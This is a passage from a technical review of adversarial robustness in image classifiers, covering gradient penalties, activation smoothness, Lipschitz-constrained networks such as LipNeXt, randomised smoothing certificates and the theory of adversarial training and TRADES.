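The 0.225 converts the budget to the scale of the network's input pixels. For comparison, they trained the same network with the best available adversarial training recipe, which computes each adversarial example with three PGD steps. Both recipes included label smoothing, so it does not explain the difference between them. The robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack.

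| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalised network reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation, without training on adversarial examples. The gap in robust accuracy widens as the perturbation budget grows, as expected of a first-order method. Increasing the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. The method still needs two and a half times the computation of ordinary training, and it loses about as much clean accuracy as adversarial training does.

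Gradient penalties can mask gradients, but three tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues gave no sign of this. Doubling the number of attack steps for every part of AutoAttack except Square Attack changed the success rate by 0.02 points. Adversarial examples computed on the adversarially trained network were less effective than those computed on the penalised network itself, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the attack budget grew. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the penalised network's accuracy was 46.66% under PGD and 39.60% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell nearly as much, from 48.85% to 42.05%, so PGD alone overestimated the robustness of both.

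The activation function explained much of the earlier disappointing results. Older image networks mostly use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Swin Transformers use GELU, a similar function whose slope changes gradually. To isolate the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GELU or another smooth function, SiLU, and briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy. They then trained all three versions with the penalty and with adversarial training.

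| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The choice of activation function improves the results of adversarial training by a point or two, but it determines whether the penalty works at all. Reducing the penalty requires calculating how a small change in the weights would change the gradient. A ReLU unit's slope stays at exactly 0 or 1 until its input crosses zero, where it jumps, so the derivatives used in gradient descent don't reflect a nearby jump. The slope of a smooth activation changes gradually, so gradient descent can use that change to reduce the penalty.

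Some smoothness penalties do work with ReLU. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where much weaker penalties sufficed for a much smaller budget. CURE compares gradients at two separate points, so it can detect jumps in the gradient between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite distance between the points partly because the second derivative of a ReLU network's scores is zero almost everywhere and would not reveal the bends. On ImageNet, training with the penalty collapsed even with smooth activations unless the optimiser adapted its step sizes and started with very small ones.

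The remaining gap between the penalty and adversarial training looks like a mild form of the flat-point problem. On clean images, the two Swin Transformers had the same average gradient norm, 0.31, against 28.7 for the ordinary network. Their largest second derivatives were also similar, at 0.79 and 0.75, against around a million for the ordinary network, so the penalised network did not typically have sharp curvature where its gradient was small. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from the clean images towards the attacked ones, the gradient and the curvature both rose faster in the penalised network. It was therefore less smooth than the adversarially trained network a short distance from the points where they had measured smoothness during training.

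The direction of the gradient may matter as well as its size. In the ordinary network, the largest gradients tended to lie in flat areas of a picture, while in both robust networks they lay along the edges of objects. Training a network to align its gradients with image edges, without penalising their size, gave 35.02% robust accuracy.

### Later work on activations and curvature

Later work has examined the shape of the activation function more closely, mostly in adversarially trained networks. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with a family of activations whose sharpness they could adjust. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. Such activations are still smooth, but far sharper than the standard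 SiLU, whose largest second derivative is 0.5. They trained only one network per setting, so the exact limits of this range are uncertain.

Their explanation also involves the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights, which was lowest in the best range. Low curvature of this kind tends to help a network keep its robustness on new images. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, had found that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as adversarial training continues. This held even for activations that are not smooth. In adversarial training, moderate curvature in the activation therefore seems to matter more than smoothness, but neither study tested whether the same holds for gradient penalties.

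*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which aims to stabilise explanations of a network's answers, still describes penalties on the input Jacobian as computationally demanding. It advocates implicit regularisation, which influences curvature indirectly. Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation can also reduce curvature, but it is unclear how to apply this to vision transformers, whose activations are already smooth.

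A penalty averaged over training images also does not limit the gradient at other inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm at any input (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026), and it can be very high even when the average is low. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same distinction to curvature. It computes an upper bound on the whole network's curvature from the properties of its layers and penalises that bound. Because the bound holds for every input, it can support a proof of robustness.

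## Smoothness with a guarantee

A limit on the Lipschitz constant applies to every pair of inputs, so it also rules out the sharp changes in output that a gradient penalty can leave close to a training image. If developers build a network with a known Lipschitz constant, they can calculate a radius around each input within which no perturbation can change the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the guarantee that takes the least computation of any currently known, because it needs only the scores from a single run of the network. The alternative is to prove robustness after training, with a verifier or by tracking the possible range of every unit's output from layer to layer. Complete verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

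### One bound per layer

Suppose one layer can increase the distance between two points by a factor of at most 3, and the next by a factor of at most 2. Together they can increase it by a factor of at most 6. For a network $f$ whose $N$ layers have constants $K_1$ to $K_N$, this gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{N} K_\ell.$$

With Euclidean distances, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, $\lVert W \rVert_2$, which is the largest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. GELU's is about 1.13.

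The product bound is easy to compute but often far too large. Twenty layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, give a bound of about a million. The true constant may be much lower, because layers can undo each other's stretching. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite, the two cancel, so the true constant is 1 although the bound is 100.

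Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Luo and colleagues note. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, gives tighter bounds, but Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) say in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of activation units. They reduce the computation by splitting the constraint into one per layer and checking each on a random low-dimensional projection. Most researchers avoid the problem by designing layers for which the simple product is small and close to the exact constant.

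### Spectral normalisation

The most direct design divides each weight matrix by its own spectral norm:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert_2}.$$

Every linear layer then has a constant of 1, so the product of these constants is also 1. Miyato and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 to stabilise the training of image generators. SNGP, the single-pass uncertainty method, uses a version with an adjustable cap.

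Finding the spectral norm of a large matrix exactly takes too long to repeat at every training step, so developers estimate it by power iteration. This starts from a random vector $u$ and repeats

$$v \leftarrow \frac{W^{\top} u}{\lVert W^{\top} u \rVert_2}, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{W v}{\lVert W v \rVert_2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma} = u^{\top} W v.$$

Each round enlarges the part of $v$ along the most-stretched direction more than the rest, so $v$ turns towards that direction. For example, if a matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, starting $v$ at (0.6, 0.8) gives successive estimates of 1.44, 1.92 and 1.995, and the true value is 2. Convergence is faster the more the largest stretching factor exceeds the second largest.

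The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early can invalidate a guarantee. A developer who stopped at 1.92 would get a matrix with a norm of 1.04. Over twenty such layers the constant could reach 2.2, and any radius computed assuming a constant of 1 would be more than twice the radius that can be proved.

Spectral normalisation can also make a network much less sensitive than the limit requires. In the example of the two cancelling layers, it divides both matrices by 10. The pair then shrinks every distance by a factor of 100, so the true constant is 0.01, while the bound is 1. The certified radius depends on the differences between the class scores, which shrink by the same factor.

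### Orthogonal layers and sorting activations

An orthogonal matrix satisfies $W^{\top} W = I$ and so preserves the length of every vector. Multiplying by such a matrix in each layer therefore neither stretches nor shrinks the signal, however many layers there are.

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Several constructions get round this by training an unrestricted matrix and converting it. For any square matrix $V$, the difference $B = V - V^{\top}$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign, and the matrix exponential

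$$\exp(B) = I + B + \tfrac{1}{2} B^2 + \cdots$$

is then orthogonal. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of $B$ are $-0.5$ and $0.5$, the result is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The Cayley transform, $(I - B)^{-1}(I + B)$, also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one, but requires a matrix inversion.

Most image networks use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position and are harder to make orthogonal. Some methods convert the image and the filter to frequencies with a Fourier transform, which takes a lot of computation for large images. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) build the filter from small orthogonal pieces, and the computation this takes does not depend on the size of the image. On a ResNet-34 with batches of 128 images,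 their method took 1.75 times as long to train as an unconstrained network, while a Fourier-based method took 4.3 times as long. With batches of 512, their method's slowdown was 13%. Their code is part of *Orthogonium* (2026), an open library of orthogonal layers.

Activation functions can still reduce the sensitivity that orthogonal layers preserve. ReLU turns (3, −4) into (3, 0), which cuts the length from 5 to 3. GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, (3, −4) becomes (−4, 3), and the length stays at 5.

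In a small example network, the first layer turns one input $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)/\sqrt{2}$, and the last layer combines two values with weights of size $1/\sqrt{2}$. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1. With sorting between them and final weights $-1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$, the output is $|x|$. With ReLU and two positive weights, it is $|x|/2$. The bound on the slope is 1 in both cases, but the ReLU network's slope reaches only $1/2$. Anil and colleagues found that a network with limited spectral norms has to preserve the size of its gradients at every layer to remain expressive.

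### From a margin to a radius

Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores in the $\ell_2$ norm, and let $m = z_a - z_b$ be the margin between the highest score and the second highest. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by some vector $\Delta$, whose length is at most $K \lVert \delta \rVert_2$. The margin changes by $\Delta_a - \Delta_b$. For a given length, this difference is most negative when $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are equal and opposite and no other score changes, so

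$$|\Delta_a - \Delta_b| \le \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{2}\, K \lVert \delta \rVert_2.$$

The second class cannot overtake the first while this is smaller than $m$. The same argument covers every other class, since each starts further behind. The certified radius is therefore

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\, K}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified radius is 0.354. Papers on Lipschitz networks usually test a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, which this prediction passes. It fails at a radius of 1, the usual test in work on randomised smoothing, because that would require a margin of 1.41.

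The guarantee is much smaller in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $55.4\,\epsilon$, so a radius of 0.354 covers only changes of up to 0.0064 per value, or 1.6/255. Covering the common limit of 8/255 would require an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.74 and a margin of 2.46. An $\ell_\infty$ Lipschitz constant $K_\infty$ can also give a certificate directly, with $r = m / (2K_\infty)$, but orthogonal layers do not keep that constant low. For example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns (1, 1) into (1.41, 0), which raises the largest entry by 41%.

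Even in the $\ell_2$ norm, the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. If a two-class score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but rises with a slope of only 0.5 between the decision boundary and the image, the certificate covers half the true distance. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to avoid this by having a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, so that the score equals the distance to the boundary.

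### Large margins cost accuracy

A small Lipschitz constant alone does not produce useful certificates. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its constant gives a network with a constant of 1 that makes the same predictions, but the margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii do not change. Training must also increase the margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed one way to do this in 2018, which is to add $\sqrt{2}\,K c$ to every wrong score during training, where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant and $c$ is the desired radius. For a radius of 36/255 and a constant of 1, the correct score then has to lead by at least 0.20 for the prediction to count as correct.

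Boissin and colleagues measured this trade-off by training networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under two settings of the loss. They report certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255.

| Data and loss setting | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, for accuracy | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, for robustness | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| ImageNet, for accuracy | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, for robustness | 42.1% | 26.3% |

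The accurate CIFAR-10 network had only 2.3 million parameters, compared with 41.3 million for the robust one, so a constant of 1 does not prevent high accuracy. The two ImageNet networks were the same size, and requiring larger margins lowered clean accuracy by 26 points. The zeros mean only that no correct prediction had a margin large enough for the proof.

More training data reduced the trade-off. With extra images and a training recipe from earlier work, a CIFAR-10 network about the same size as the robust one reached 85.3% clean accuracy and 75.0% certified accuracy.

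### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write in *LipNeXt* that, until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and gains levelled off quickly beyond that size. They attribute this to the computation needed to build orthogonal matrices, which their network, LipNeXt, avoids in two ways.

First, the weights are orthogonal from the start and stay so throughout training. Instead of adding a correction to a weight matrix $X$, each step multiplies it by a small rotation:

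$$X \leftarrow X \exp(A),$$

where $A$ is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Large networks need small training steps, so $A$ is small and the first few terms of the exponential suffice. If the size of $A$ is below 0.05, the optimiser uses only $I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2$. The neglected terms leave small errors that would add up, so after each pass through the data the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

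Second, LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to a single channel, with the image edges joined in a loop, preserves all distances only if its filter has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, dividing them among the four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%. The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so it also preserves lengths.

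On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. The earlier networks in the table are LiResNet and BRONet. A dash marks a result that Hu and colleagues did not list.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, for 1 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
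| BRONet, extra data | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement at radius 1 is large, but the only earlier network compared at that radius is the small LiResNet. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images, although it has 23 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is almost five points higher. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so it may have room to improve. Training is fairly fast for its size. One pass through the data took 17.8 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

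In a smaller experiment with 400 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points, to 26.8%. On CIFAR-10, a larger network did better on clean images but worse at the larger radii, a form of robust overfitting. Certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3% when the network grew from 64 to 256 million parameters. Adding generated images reversed this, and a network of 512 million parameters then reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified 81.7% of images at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

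These networks are still far less accurate than the best unprotected ones. The largest LipNeXt is 27 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images than the ordinary Swin Transformer from the gradient-penalty tests. The adversarially trained Swin kept 56% accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, such perturbations can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 6.1, which is 43 times the radius of 36/255. Nobody has proved that the Swin network resists all such perturbations, but the comparison shows how small the provable radii are.

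### Transformers

Swin and most other leading image and language networks use attention, in which each token (an image patch or a piece of text) receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, $t$ and $-t$, and all the layer's weights are 1. The output for the first token is a weighted average of all three, where each token's averaging weight is proportional to $e$ raised to the product of that token and the first. Because the first token is 0, the averaging weights are equal and the output is 0. If the first token rises slightly, the average shifts its weight towards $t$, and the output changes $(1 + 2t^2)/3$ times as fast as the token. This rate is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$,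 and it keeps growing with $t$, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

Pixel values are limited, so a bound exists over the inputs a network can actually receive. But the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens, and multiplying them over many layers soon makes them useless. Luo and colleagues describe two redesigns of attention. In 2021, Kim and colleagues replaced attention's dot products with squared distances, which makes the bound independent of the size of the inputs, though it still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. LipsFormer, from 2023, compares only the directions of tokens. It also replaces the usual normalisation layer, which divides by a standard deviation and so becomes infinitely steep as the values approach one another. Its attention bound still grows with the square of the number of tokens. LipNeXt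 has a layout similar to that of recent transformer-like networks but uses shifts instead of attention.

For text, another problem is how to measure a perturbation. In 2024, Rocamora and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They trained classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that distance, but these were convolutional networks, not transformers.

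### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Kopetzki and colleagues applied to Dirichlet networks, gives a guarantee for any classifier, including a transformer, without restricting its layers. If $f$ is the base classifier and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value, the answer is the class that wins the vote over the noisy copies:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, P\left(f(x + \eta) = c\right).$$

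The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier $g$ and not to $f$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that if the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

changes the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For $p = 0.9$ it is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.32.

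The formula comes from the least stable base classifier that fits the observed vote. Among all classifiers that return the winning class for 90% of noisy copies, the one whose vote falls fastest as the image moves has a single flat boundary, with the winning class on one side. For an image on that side at a distance $d$ from the boundary, the winning class gets a share $\Phi(d/\sigma)$ of the vote. A share of 0.9 therefore puts the image $1.28\,\sigma$ from the boundary, where the vote falls to one half. Every other classifier with the same vote is at least as stable. Smoothing therefore also limits a Lipschitz constant, because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, however erratic $f$ is.

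The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of 13.9, about 43 times the certified radius of 0.32. An ordinary network can hardly recognise anything in such images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares networks trained with and without noisy images, using noise suited to $\ell_1$ perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5, one certificate based on Laplace noise covered 10.6% of images for an ordinary network and 55.7% for one trained on noise. With uniform noise, the figures were 10.2% and 69.8%. A network that always gave the same answer would score 10%. An alternative to training on noise is to clean the noisy copies with a separate denoising network before classifying them.

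Smoothing takes a lot of computation because nobody can compute $p$ exactly. The system has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a value that is below the true $p$ with high confidence. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the lower limit on $p$ at an error probability of 0.001 is $0.001^{1/n}$, which is always less than 1, and this limits the radius. The table gives the largest radius the system can certify with $\sigma = 0.25$.

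| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

At the larger sizes, ten times as much computation raises the limit by only about 0.15. More noise raises it faster but also hides more of the image. With few samples, certificates can be well below what the classifier withstands in practice. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which used 200 samples, robustness measured by attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arose because the attacks came from a different model and the measured robustness covered only inputs that the classifier had got right.

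Hu and colleagues report that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. They also object that a probabilistic certificate can be wrong. Error rates are usually below 0.1%, which they consider too high where a guarantee has to be absolute. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network.

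The difference in speed is greatest for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel in an image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, cite a smoothing method that took 153,600 samples and 1,204 seconds for one street scene. Their Lipschitz network certifies a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in less than 0.1 seconds. They measured it to be about 600 times faster than smoothing methods with comparable certificates.

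Their certificate also uses the fact that an attacker must share one budget across all the pixels. The squared changes in all the scores can add up to at most $(K\epsilon)^2$, and changing the label of a pixel with certified radius $r$ uses at least $(Kr)^2$. Suppose four correctly labelled pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with $K = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, so the squared budget is 0.0625. Changing the first three labels takes at least 0.06, which leaves too little to change the fourth, so at least a quarter of the labels stay correct. Checking each pixel separately would give the same guarantee here. With $\epsilon = 0.35$, separate checks would guarantee no correct labels, but the shared budget still guarantees one, because changing all four takes at least 0.15 and the squared budget is only 0.1225.

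Smoothing takes more computation than a Lipschitz network but has given higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to remove the noise before an existing classifier saw the image. The largest LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 36/255, a radius less than a third as large. Smoothing can use the strongest available classifier unchanged, whereas a Lipschitz network has to be trained to be accurate within the constraint. Smoothing is therefore the better choice when there is time for thousands of runs per image, but a system that has to respond within a fraction of a second needs a Lipschitz network.

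### Changes outside the certified radius

Smoothing with Gaussian noise has the same weakness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm as a Lipschitz network. A radius of 0.32 on CIFAR-10 covers changes of only 1.5/255 per value. Covering 8/255 with a vote of 90% would require $\sigma = 1.36$, and with pixel values between 0 and 1, that much noise leaves almost nothing of the picture. The problem is worse for larger images. At 224 by 224 pixels, an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 covers only 0.66/255 per value, which is less than one step between pixel values in an image file.

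Common corruptions usually lie outside the radius as well. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 5% of the pixel range gives a perturbation of length 2.8, eight times the radius of 0.354 in the earlier example. Even faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of 0.55. The network may well classify both images correctly, but the certificate does not cover them. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists extensions of smoothing that address rotation, translation, and attacks that alter only a few input values. Each needs its own kind of noise and a separate proof, so the developer still has to know which changes to expect.

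A certificate also does not depend on whether the answer is right. Brau and colleagues stress that it guarantees a stable prediction, so a network that is confidently wrong about an image will stay wrong throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy can exclude such images only because the test set has correct labels. The largest LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of ImageNet images. In use, it would attach a radius to those answers too, and a user could not tell from the radius which were wrong.

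## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training attacks a network throughout training, and so lowers the loss at the points an attack reaches, which may be some distance from the original images. It does not restrict the network's layers and gives no certificate of robustness.

### From a pool of examples to a min-max objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and also trained on them. To find a perturbation $r$ that moves an image $x$ into a wrong class $l$, they minimised

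$$c \lVert r \rVert + L(\theta, x + r, l)$$

with a general-purpose optimiser, and searched for a value of $c$ that kept $r$ small. They kept a pool of such examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones and mixed it into the training data. A small MNIST network then misclassified under 1.2% of clean test images, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. The gain appeared only when they attacked the outputs of the hidden layers too, an idea that returns in work on language models. For this network they reported only the clean error, so the result does not show whether it had become harder to fool.

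The search was too slow for large experiments, but FGSM was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new adversarial examples for every batch. They minimised the average of the losses on each clean image and its FGSM counterpart. On MNIST, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

Mądry and colleagues then stated the goal as a single optimisation problem:

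$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The attack solves the inner maximisation problem, and training solves the outer minimisation problem. If the average worst-case loss were close to zero, hardly any perturbation within the budget could cause an error. FGSM gives a crude solution to the inner problem, and PGD gives a better one. Mądry and colleagues trained only on the attacked images.

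Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, give what has become a common recipe for CIFAR-10. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 training images with their labels.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget of 8/255.
3. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 each.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the resulting images with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower it.

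Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255. The allowed range for each value is 16/255 wide, so the attack can cross all of it from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of the same size, which add up to 14/255, just short of the full width. They saw no benefit in attacking an image from several random starts in one iteration, because each image gets a new random start on the next pass through the data.

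### Why the gradient at the attacked image can be used

The weight update treats the attacked image as fixed. But changing the weights also changes which perturbation is the worst, and the update takes no account of that. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, explains why this can be legitimate. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss within the budget for one image. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, then

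$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

When a perturbation maximises the loss, changing it slightly has no first-order effect on the loss, so the attacker's response to a small weight update can be ignored.

For example, a model with one weight $\theta$ and one input value perturbed by $\delta$ might have the loss $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$. At $\theta = 2$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = 2$. The maximum loss, $\theta^2/2$, has a slope of 2 there, which matches the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ when $\delta$ is held at 2. If the attack stops early at $\delta = 1$, the derivative is 1, half the true slope. At $\delta = 0$ the derivative is zero, and training makes no progress. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns of the same failure, in which a point that is not a true maximum gives a zero direction and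 gradient descent stalls.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges. The theorem also requires smoothness, and ReLU networks are not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least lowers the loss at that adversarial example. However, the loss may rise at a worse perturbation that PGD missed. A falling training loss under PGD is therefore encouraging, but it does not prove that the worst-case loss is falling.

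Even finding the exact worst-case perturbation may not be enough to lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximum gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The corollary can fail when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Suppose perturbations A and B tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) for A and (1, −1) for B. Per unit of step size, a step against A's gradient lowers the loss at A by 5 but raises the loss at B by 1, so the worst-case loss rises however small the step.

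To fix this, Latorre and colleagues compute several adversarial examples per image and combine their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes. In the example, one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's gives (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses by 1. Near-ties are probably common, since Mądry and colleagues found many maxima with similar losses around each image. On CIFAR-10, the combined direction made robustness rise faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a very common design, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

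*Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces larger and more variable weight gradients than ordinary training, which slows the standard optimiser. It proposes limiting how much each image contributes to the batch's average gradient.

### Penalising the difference between two answers

The min-max objective compares the network's output on the attacked image with the label, while two related methods compare it with the network's output on the clean image.

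Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds the penalty

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta)\right],$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for input $x$. The penalty needs no label, so training can also use unlabelled images. Finding the perturbation takes some care, because the divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and so is its gradient. Close to the image it grows with the square of the distance:

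$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta)\right] \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_c p_c \left( \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} \right)^2.$$

Power iteration, the procedure that spectral normalisation relies on, finds the direction in which this grows fastest.

The formula also shows that this is a smoothness penalty. It measures how sensitive the probabilities are in the most damaging direction, whereas a Jacobian penalty adds up the sensitivity of the scores in all directions.

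TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies the idea to labelled images and the usual attack budget. It starts from a division of the errors under attack, which Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, summarise as natural error plus boundary error. For a network with 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, the natural error is 10% and the boundary error is 30%. The loss has one term for each part:

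$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta)\right].$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds the perturbation, starting from slight random noise because the gradient at the image itself is zero. It searches the whole range of allowed perturbations, so it can find sharp changes in the network's output away from the image that a gradient penalty misses.

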